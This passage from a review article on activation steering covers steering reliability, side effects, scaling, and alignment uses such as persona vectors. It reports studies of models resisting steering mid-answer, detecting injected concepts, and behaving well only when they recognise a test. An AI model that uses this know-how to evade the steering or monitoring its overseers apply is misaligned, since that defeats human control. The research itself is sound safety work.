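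Here the letter changes the slope, whereas models' familiar tendency to favour one letter changes *m* before any steering. Correcting for that tendency therefore doesn't help. Balanced data may keep the letter out of the vector, but the vector's effect on later layers can still depend on which letter stands for the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found something similar with function vectors. When the experimenters changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new scheme, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label.

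Mostly the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical orderings). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. This may not extend to other kinds of vector, because Da Silva and colleagues' results for task vectors varied a great deal between models.

### Changed prompts

A useful vector should keep working when someone rewrites the prompt. To test this, Tan and colleagues added sentences that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", in the system prompt or before the question. They then computed vectors under one kind of prompt and used them to steer the model under another.

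The rank correlation between steerability on the original prompts and on the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so behaviours that were easy or hard to steer on the original prompts tended to stay that way. On average, though, the effects shrank on the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen. A test on the original kind of prompt is therefore an easy way to rule out bad vectors, but a vector that passes needs testing again on the prompts it will be used on.

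Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Even a weak relationship is a problem for the method, since people mostly want to steer models towards things they don't already do.

### Seven ways to collect the activations

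Better training prompts might produce more reliable vectors. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of training prompt on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 of the same datasets. The standard kind is a question followed by the target answer or its opposite, and they recorded the activation at that answer. The other six kinds add an instruction, five worked examples or both, with or without the appended answer. They computed each vector from 250 contrast pairs and tested it on 500 new questions.

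Vectors from all seven kinds of prompt moved the model in the right direction on average, and no kind was clearly best. Between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the kind of prompt, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Yet the vectors themselves were quite different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 for two vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt.

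*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this study, reports that the kind of prompt used to make a vector had little effect on which datasets were steerable, but much more on which inputs were. For some pairs of prompt kinds, the inputs that one vector moved most were, if anything, those that the other moved least. So whether a given question is anti-steerable depends partly on how the researcher made the vector.

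These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who more than doubled the success rate by changing the source of the activations, but the experiments measured different things. Braun and colleagues measured shifts between two fixed answers, using one layer and mostly one strength, whereas Ye and colleagues judged free-form replies and tuned both layer and strength. The format of Braun and colleagues' test questions may also have favoured the standard prompts, which resembled those questions most closely.

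### Arrows that agree and arrows that cancel

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict which datasets are steerable. The first is how closely the individual activation differences agree in direction.

Each contrast pair can be drawn as an arrow on a map, from the activation without the behaviour to the activation with it. The steering vector is the average of these arrows. In one made-up dataset, all four arrows point roughly east: (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). In another, two point roughly east, (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two point mostly north or south and slightly west, (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). All eight arrows have the same length, about 2.24.

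| | Steering vector | Average cosine similarity with the arrows | Arrow length ÷ vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows agree | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| Arrows disagree | (0.5, 0) | 0.22 | 4.5 |

The second vector is short because the arrows mostly cancel, so adding it at a given strength has less effect. It also points slightly against two of the four arrows. If the behaviour on those two inputs depends on moving along their own arrows, adding the vector will make the behaviour less likely.

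The last two columns are closely related. If *θᵢ* is the angle between arrow *Δᵢ* and the steering vector *v*, then

**|v| = average of |Δᵢ| cos θᵢ**

Braun found that the arrows within each dataset have similar lengths, so the ratio in the last column is about 1 divided by their average cosine similarity. Braun reports ratios near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. These correspond to average similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25, so the arrows are far from parallel even in the most steerable datasets.

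The second property is how well the two classes of activation separate along the steering direction. Place every activation on a line through the two class averages, with the average for the behaviour at +1 and the average without it at −1. The separation is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread:

**d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]**

With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class, *d′* is 4. If the classes are bell-shaped, about 2% of the activations without the behaviour fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, *d′* is 1 and 31% do. Adding the vector at strength 1 moves every activation 2 units along the line. When the standard deviation is 0.5, this moves nearly all the activations without the behaviour across the midpoint. When it is 2, an activation's position on the line is a poor guide to the behaviour, so moving it may not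 change the behaviour much.

Agreement and separation were associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. But agreement doesn't seem to make steering work. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the arrows agree much more closely, but steering was no more reliable. Vectors from ten pairs were often almost identical to vectors from 500. The arrows probably agreed more because every pair now contained the same two instructions. High agreement is a good sign only when it comes from the behaviour rather than from wording the prompts share.

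### How much the predictors explain

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Unlike *d′*, it counts the spread in every direction. They correlated each predictor with steerability over all combinations of dataset and layer. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, and the table shows the rest as "unexplained":

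| Model | Signal-to-noise correlation | Unexplained | Agreement correlation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 41% | 0.70 | 51% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 34% | 0.78 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 33% | 0.81 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 34% | 0.82 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 52% | 0.63 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 44% | 0.68 | 54% |

Across all models, the signal-to-noise correlation was 0.76, which leaves 42% of the variance unexplained. That is strong enough to help researchers avoid hopeless datasets, but too weak to guarantee that promising ones will work. These figures also describe whole datasets, so they can't be used to predict which inputs within a dataset steering will fail on.

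Part of the correlation may come from vector length alone. A longer vector raises the signal-to-noise ratio and, unless researchers rescale it, steerability too. Length can't explain all of the correlation, because Braun and colleagues' predictors also tracked the share of anti-steerable inputs, and lengthening a vector doesn't by itself reverse a push in the wrong direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai argue that a high ratio shows that averaging has found the right direction. They built artificial activations by mixing a known true direction with other features that acted as noise. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference-of-means vector matched the true direction. This supports their explanation, but they built the data around a single true direction, and some behaviours may not have one.

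Good separation does not guarantee that a vector will steer the model in the intended direction. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, but make the model express the concept less as the steering strength increases.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead converts activations from a middle layer directly into token scores, skipping the remaining layers, and measures how often the right answer scores highest. Across 24 families of one-word questions, this accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 77 percentage points, but it typically changed probabilities by less than one point on questions about odd and even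 numbers.

These correlations are higher than Bhattarai and Alhanai's, but the test was easier because each family had two possible answers and a uniform format. Across five more varied families, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. A vector that works at a late layer may also do little more than raise the score of one word, and no single word expresses a trait such as honesty.

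### When a vector strengthens the wrong answer

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for reversals on single inputs. It argues that a direction computed from correct and incorrect answers may mostly track which answer the model already assigns a higher probability. On many tests that answer is usually the correct one, so the direction is easy to mistake for one that tracks correctness.

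When a vector built to favour correct answers was added to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety, it pushed the model towards whichever answer it already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong. Probes were also trained on pairs of wrong answers to pick the more probable one. Although they had seen no correct answers in training, on two of the tests they were better at choosing the correct answer than a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability.

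Steering need not reinforce what a model already prefers. When the researchers computed vectors from questions where the wrong answer was more probable, the vectors pointed nearly the opposite way. By the same logic, a vector for a trait that the model usually rejects should push towards less likely answers, and might backfire on the few questions where the model already shows the trait. This would also help explain why Tan and colleagues' vectors transferred better between prompts under which the model behaved similarly.

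The account is appealing because anyone can check it before steering by looking at the model's unsteered preference. But the steering evidence comes from one small model and questions with fixed answers. The account also doesn't obviously explain the biases towards particular letters, so it probably describes only one of several causes of anti-steerable inputs.

### Criticisms of the tests

Researchers who documented these failures also criticised how the field tested steering. In late 2024, most tests used multiple-choice questions, groups usually tested their methods on their own datasets, and many papers lacked strong baselines. Researchers rarely measured how much steering harmed other abilities, and hardly ever explained when a constant vector should work.

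Later work has addressed some of these criticisms. AxBench introduced a common test of free-form replies with stronger baselines. The suite by Yang and colleagues also measures side effects and how much of a method's improvement remains when it is trained on only 6 to 72 examples instead of 144. The geometric predictors are a first step toward the missing theory, but they are still only correlations. The criticism of multiple-choice tests still applies to most research on reliability. Tan, Braun, Bhattarai and their colleagues all measured shifts between two given answers, so the finding that about a third of inputs are anti-steerable may not hold for ordinary writing.

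### Predicting and repairing failures on single inputs

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million free-form replies with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model classified each reply as lacking the concept, succeeding, or no longer answering the prompt coherently. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded in only 16–22% of attempts, though this counts every strength tested, including bad ones. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to produce than personas or topics.

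They then tried to predict the result from the first few tokens:

1. Generate up to six tokens with steering.
2. Run the model on the same tokens without steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers, for example by checking whether the change still points along the steering vector.
4. Give these measurements to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which predicts one of the three outcomes.

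The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, averaged about 0.80 across the three outcomes on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. It detected 87–93% of the replies that steering had made incoherent. Its usual mistake was to classify successful steering as too weak, which it did in 20–37% of successful cases.

This helps in choosing a strength for each prompt. Fan and colleagues used the predictions to decide which strengths to try first, and reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. The method can't help with a prompt on which no strength works. It also doesn't identify anti-steerable inputs, because a reply that moved away from the concept gets the same label as one that didn't move.

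Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, try to repair such inputs by varying the strength. They compare the steering vector with a vector for the concept in the prompt, use the cosine similarity to choose a range of likely strengths, and sample several candidates. They then measure how each one changes the gap between the two answers. This table shows the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction:

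| Model | Baseline | Variable strength | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 77.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% | 61.7% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.2% | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.8% | 87.5% | 50.6% |

The gains are large on the two smallest models, but on the two largest, between 22% and 38% of prompts still moved the wrong way or not at all. Measuring the candidates also requires knowing the desired answer, which someone using a model on new questions often won't know. Because a negative strength moves an anti-steerable input the right way, a search over strengths can improve the score without making the vector a better representation of the concept.

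Other methods adjust the direction or strength of steering for each input. *IDEEA* (2026) adapts the direction to the input. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering when the activation already matches the desired behaviour, and weakens it or switches it off when the prompt is unlike the contrast data. Leaving an input unsteered is better than steering it away from the desired behaviour. But many of the anti-steerable inputs that Tan, Braun and their colleagues found came from the same datasets as the contrast pairs, so a check for unfamiliar prompts would probably miss most of them.

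## How strong steering can be before it damages the model, and when models resist it

Even a vector that points the right way for a given input works only within a usable range of strengths, where it changes the target behaviour but leaves the model coherent and capable. Below that range, the model behaves as before, and above it, the model repeats itself, ignores the question or gets worse at unrelated tasks.

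Steering needs a minimum strength because the unsteered model is usually more likely to produce some other behaviour. Suppose the log-odds of the target behaviour are −4 without steering, and each unit of strength adds 2. The behaviour then becomes more likely than not above a strength of 2. If the text breaks down at 5, the usable range runs from 2 to 5. A behaviour that started at −12 would need a strength above 6, so the text would break down before the behaviour became likely.

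Strong steering can damage a model partly because most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. Adding a long steering vector therefore shrinks the original information in the activation. If an activation has length 10 and the added vector is perpendicular to it and equally long, the original information shrinks to 71% of its usual size after rescaling. If the added vector has length 30, it shrinks to 32%. Strong steering also gives the later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

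For both reasons, a more informative measure than *α* alone is the length of the added vector relative to the activation:

**relative strength = |αv| / |h|**

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, controlled this ratio directly in 17 open models. In one case they steered towards Paris and measured how much more probable words about Paris became relative to words about Tokyo. Across their test concepts, the effect rose with steering strength, peaked at a low or moderate value, and then fell as the model's predictions degraded, so too much steering can weaken the behaviour it targets. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar peak in free-form answers, which occurs because instruction following and fluency drop at high strengths.

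### What steering costs in capability

If researchers choose a strength and report its performance on the same questions, the usable range can look wider than it is. Raj (November 2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoided this by freezing every setting before the final tests. The experiment applied contrastive activation addition to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, making things up and accepting shutdown. The procedure for each behaviour was:

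1. Compute the vector from one set of questions.
2. Choose the layer where it has the largest effect on a second set.
3. Try four strengths in each direction at that layer. Measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science and common sense.
4. Keep the strength with the largest effect on behaviour, provided that the loss on every test stays within a fixed budget. If no strength qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
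5. Freeze the layer and strength, and test them on new questions.

The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj applied them cautiously, by requiring the whole 95% confidence interval for each change in accuracy to stay above the permitted loss. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases for each budget:

| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering | Still changed behaviour | Stayed within budget | Did both |
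|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (77%) |

Steering shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the settings and by almost the same amount, 12.4 points, on the new ones. Capability was harder to preserve, especially with the smallest budget.

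Some of the failures at 1 point are probably statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. If steering switched 4% of 1,500 answers between correct and incorrect, half in each direction, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would extend about one point either side of zero. A vector that did no net harm would then barely pass or barely fail.

Raj also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed behaviour. The controls were random directions of equal length, vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels within contrast pairs, and random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts just as much. In every model, the average effect of each kind of control was between −1.1 and +1.4 points. The effect of steering therefore depended on the vector's direction, not on general damage to the model.

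The capability budget protected only the tests it covered. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.2 points. This average is rough because Raj used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and by more at higher relative strengths. Steering may lower mathematics scores more than multiple-choice scores because the model has to write a long solution while being steered, and one early mistake can make the answer wrong.

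Free-form answers revealed another problem. A judge model scored how strongly they showed three of the behaviours, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making things up | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering away from made-up claims seems to have produced slightly more of them, perhaps because steering in either direction interferes with recalling facts. Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish its answer, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A strength that looks safe on two-choice questions may therefore be too high for ordinary writing.

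Strong steering can also make a model's answers more alike, which is easy to miss when a judge reads them one at a time. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the diversity of steered answers from two OLMo-2 models by compressing whole sets of them, since repetitive sets compress better. Answers became less diverse as steering got stronger in seven of eight combinations of model and behaviour. They then used the answers as examples of bad behaviour to train a detector. When the behaviour was contradicting or going beyond a source document, the detector worked best if trained on moderately steered examples, although stronger steering produced more of the behaviour.

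### Forecasting side effects

Steering can change a model's manner in unintended ways even when the model remains fluent and keeps its test scores. Yang and colleagues compared such side effects with those of prompting, but measured them only after steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues tried to predict them in advance for 67 behaviours, using Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

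They first found the widest range of strengths for each vector at which none of the sampled answers became degenerate. An answer counted as degenerate if it was too repetitive or if its perplexity under the unsteered model, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, was more than 20% above normal. On Gemma-3-4B, some vectors reached this limit at less than a seventh of the strength at which others did, so a strength that is safe for one vector may be far too high for another.

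Side effects were common even within these limits. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Vectors tended to make answers either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation.

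Similarity between steering vectors only weakly predicts their side effects. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. Cosine similarity has the same value whichever vector is used for steering, so it can't capture the fact that two behaviours often affect each other differently. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had opposite effects like these. Similarity to the refusal direction didn't reliably predict changes in refusal, so a low value doesn't show that a vector is safe.

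Ong and colleagues instead estimate what the vector will have become by the time it reaches a later layer. Their method uses only unsteered answers:

1. Collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers, and have a judge model score each for all 67 behaviours.
2. Record the activations at the layer where steering will act and at a layer four or five layers later.
3. For each behaviour *j*, fit a linear probe *rⱼ* that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
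4. Fit a matrix *W* that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
5. For a steering vector *vᵢ*, calculate

**predicted side effect on behaviour j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ**

For example, if the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe is (1, 1), their dot product is 1, so a direct comparison predicts that the behaviour will increase. If *W* turns the steering vector into (0.5, −1), the dot product becomes −0.5, and the prediction is a decrease. Each behaviour has both a steering vector and a separate probe, so the predicted effect of steering A on B can also differ from that of steering B on A.

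Ong and colleagues tested the method on behaviours whose side effects it had not seen. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right for 68–78%, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. The largest side effects were easier to identify from which behaviours tend to change under any steering, but this requires measurements from other vectors. The main results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The forecasts are useful for deciding what to test first, but they get the direction wrong too often to replace testing.

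### When a model returns to its task

At the lower end of the range, steering may start to work and then fail partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain simple things while steering them with unrelated sparse autoencoder features. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the steering was still active. The new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics.

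Each feature's strength was adjusted so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the final attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Vectors computed from Wikipedia text gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features.

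Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and stronger steering made its text too repetitive for it to recover. These rates include only answers in which the model said it was starting over, so they leave out any in which it gradually returned to the question without saying so.

To look for a cause of these recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or another one. Setting these features to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features with similar activity to zero gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, the reduction was 30–45%. The features evidently contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happened when they were set to zero.

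A further control showed that reading off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, so the steered model may not be noticing the interference in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues began an unsteered model's answer with off-topic text from a steered one, the unsteered model restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. When it restarted, it improved its answer in about 95% of cases, compared with about 50% under steering. Continued steering therefore makes recovery harder.

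The researchers also examined how the model stays on topic after restarting. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful text before them and 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Relevant context accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest may come from something inside the model that resists the vector, or the model's correction may simply provide better context than the substitute passage did. The 54.5 may also be too high, because the researchers selected these answers for having improved.

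A 3.8% recovery rate is a small obstacle to steering, but instructing the model to stop and return to the topic when it notices a digression raised the rate to 14.8%. Anyone using steering to make a model safer would therefore need to test it with prompts that encourage the model to correct itself. The experiments steered models towards irrelevant topics, so it isn't known whether models recover as readily from steering towards honesty or refusal.

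### Whether models can detect steering

In other experiments, researchers ask models directly about their activations. In a typical prompt, from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a researcher tells the model that "thoughts" can be injected into its mind and asks whether it detects one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The models sometimes reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so in those cases they can't have inferred it from their own text, the way Llama may have.

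A model's answer may understate what its activations contain. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied any injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

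Training makes models much more reliable at detecting steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, finetuned seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Detection rates rose from at most 8.1% to between 43.3% and 95.5%, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Gemma 2 9B detected other kinds of steering vector when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference-of-means vectors it had trained on, but almost never otherwise, so the training did not produce a general ability to detect unusual activations.

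Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and steering succeeded more often after training in every case, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that the original models often became incoherent at high strengths, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. In effect, training raised the maximum usable steering strength. It also seriously harmed some models. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%.

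It is less clear that models without this training recognise steering as such. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a third option, a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept. Five open models could not reliably distinguish this prompt from a change to their activations. In the simpler test, they may answer correctly just because they detect that something is odd. Steering might also make a model say "yes" more often to any question, but *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found no such increase on unrelated factual questions in models that process images and text. A comparison prompt in that study asked for the first word that came to mind. Among the models that followed it, only Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when given the comparison prompt.

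### Whether steering weakens as models grow

If larger models recover from steering and detect it more often, the minimum strength needed to steer a model may rise with its size until it reaches the strength that damages the model. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this could happen quite soon, at least for methods that add a single vector.

Some earlier evidence points the same way. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in the three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They fitted this curve, where *x* is the number of parameters in billions and *y* is the largest effect on the probability of the correct answer:

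**y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)**

The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect. But almost all of the drop is between the two smaller models, and a curve with three adjustable constants can fit three points like these even if the effect doesn't follow that curve. The experiment also tested only one behaviour in one old family of models.

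The forum post includes a small test on Gemma 3 models, which its author had Claude run. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, which is a falcon. The test measured how often the steered model called the caracara an owl and how many of five simple Python problems it could still solve. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left their coding ability fairly intact. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so they had no usable range of strengths. The range also narrowed with model size for questions about a capital city and a planet, which were tested only on the three smaller models.

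People who replied to the post objected that it had tested only the simplest kind of steering, and recommended using more layers and more varied questions. The developer of AntiPaSTO reported no clear limit on that method between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. The choice of task also matters, because a false fact contradicts something the model knows well, while making a model more formal or more cautious need not. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, in more layers. The author agreed that using false facts might explain why steering was so hard, but still worried that it got harder as models grew. If larger models keep requiring better steering methods, a safety plan that relies on steering will work only if people keep inventing them.

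Larger studies disagree about the trend:

- Deshpande and colleagues compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined measure of behaviour, coherence and diversity. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons and the larger in 2.
- In Billa's tests on the Pythia models, the average effect of steering on the probability of the target answer roughly tripled between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, but levelled off from 2.8 billion.
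- Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found that feature steering reduced coherence from 4.57 to 2.24 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 4.95 to 3.89 in one with 70 billion.
- Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a predictor of the concept at each layer, extract the direction that most affects its prediction, and add a vector at every layer. In a later paper on this approach, they reported that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", according to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*.

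The last result supports the advice to steer more layers, but the number of layers can't be the full explanation, because Deshpande and colleagues also steered every layer in their main experiments. Differences in how researchers set the strength may explain more. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that a fixed *α* with unscaled vectors changed activations by 12% to 27% of their length across Qwen3 models of different sizes, with no steady relation to size. This procedure made steering appear to grow stronger in larger models, and in another model family it could equally make steering appear to grow weaker.

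When they instead scaled the vectors to the activations and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, steering worked at all five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 with each doubling in size, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.11 to 0.73) included zero, so there was no clear trend. Steering also worked on all five larger models, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters.

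Model size alone therefore doesn't seem to make steering fail, at least for simple concepts. But Wu, Zhao and Chen measured changes in word probabilities, and a vector can make words about Paris more likely without being strong enough to make a model believe something false. The Gemma test and the work on recovery are better evidence about changing beliefs, but they cover few models and tasks. None of these size comparisons includes a model with more than 72 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

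## Uses of steering vectors in alignment research

A steering vector that has the opposite of its intended effect on a third of inputs is a poor safeguard for a deployed model, but it can be useful in research because an experiment can average over many prompts and compare the vector's effects with those of random vectors. Alignment researchers have used steering this way to track a model's character, to check whether it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, to help another model spot dishonesty, and to explain what finetuning changes.

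### Tracking character traits

Finetuning can change a model's character in unintended ways. For example, training on flawed medical answers can make a model more likely to make things up in general. A developer can look for these changes by asking the finetuned model questions, but this reveals only the traits that the questions bring out, and only after training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring the change in the activations instead. A persona vector is a difference-of-means vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy.

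The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The rest is automatic:

1. A language model reads the description and writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions likely to bring it out.
2. The model under study answers the questions with each kind of instruction.
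3. A judge model scores the answers, and the procedure discards those that don't match their instructions.
4. The remaining answers give the difference-of-means vector.

This makes it easy to get a vector for any trait that someone can describe, though the vector may also reflect other differences between the answers.

If *v* has length 1, the dot product *h* · *v* measures how far an activation lies along the trait's direction. To see how finetuning has changed a model, a researcher runs it on the same prompts before and after, and computes

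**shift = average of h(after) · v − average of h(before) · v**

If the average for sycophancy rises from 1.0 to 3.5 while the average for evil stays at 0.2, the training has probably made the model more sycophantic but no more evil. Chen and colleagues found that such shifts closely tracked how strongly finetuned models showed each trait. They also used persona vectors to screen data before training. If the training answers lie much further along *v* than the model's own answers to the same questions, the data will probably push the model towards the trait.

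Prompting a model to show a trait doesn't provide this measurement. Monitoring also requires less of a vector than steering, because it averages over many prompts and doesn't have to work on each one. The larger risk is that the vector represents something other than the trait. Other researchers have extracted ten persona vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait, and combined them by adding and subtracting. But when Kocielnik and colleagues made vectors from Big Five profiles, the vectors changed what models said about risk without changing the risks they took. Researchers therefore need to check a persona vector against what a model does as well as how it describes itself.

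### Adding a trait's vector during training

The obvious way to suppress a trait is to subtract its vector while the model writes. Chen and colleagues also tried preventative steering, which adds the vector during finetuning and removes it afterwards. Training changes the weights only as far as doing so helps the model match the data. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, training changes the weights less in that direction.

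Suppose the data would normally move the model's activations by *s* units along *v*. If steering already supplies *α* units, the weights need to supply only the rest:

**shift learned by the weights ≈ s − α**

With *s* = 3 and no steering, the weights learn the full 3 units. With *α* = 3, they learn nothing along *v*, so the model returns to its original character when the researcher removes the vector. With *α* = 4, they learn −1, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. Real training doesn't match these figures exactly, because a model can learn a trait in ways that one vector doesn't capture.

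An instruction to show the trait could serve a similar purpose during training, so a vector is less necessary for this use than for monitoring. But researchers can adjust a vector's strength to match how strongly the data pushes the model toward the trait.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on training with a useful purpose: teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 question-and-answer conversations per fact. The model has little basis for distinguishing a new fact from a made-up claim, since neither was in its earlier training data. Training on new facts can therefore also teach it to make up answers.

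They compared two ways of undoing this effect, each at the strength that brought the model's hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | about 6% |
| Finetuned, no steering | 93% |
| Finetuned, vector subtracted while answering (strength 2.0) | 37% |
| Vector added during finetuning (strength 1.25) | 79% |

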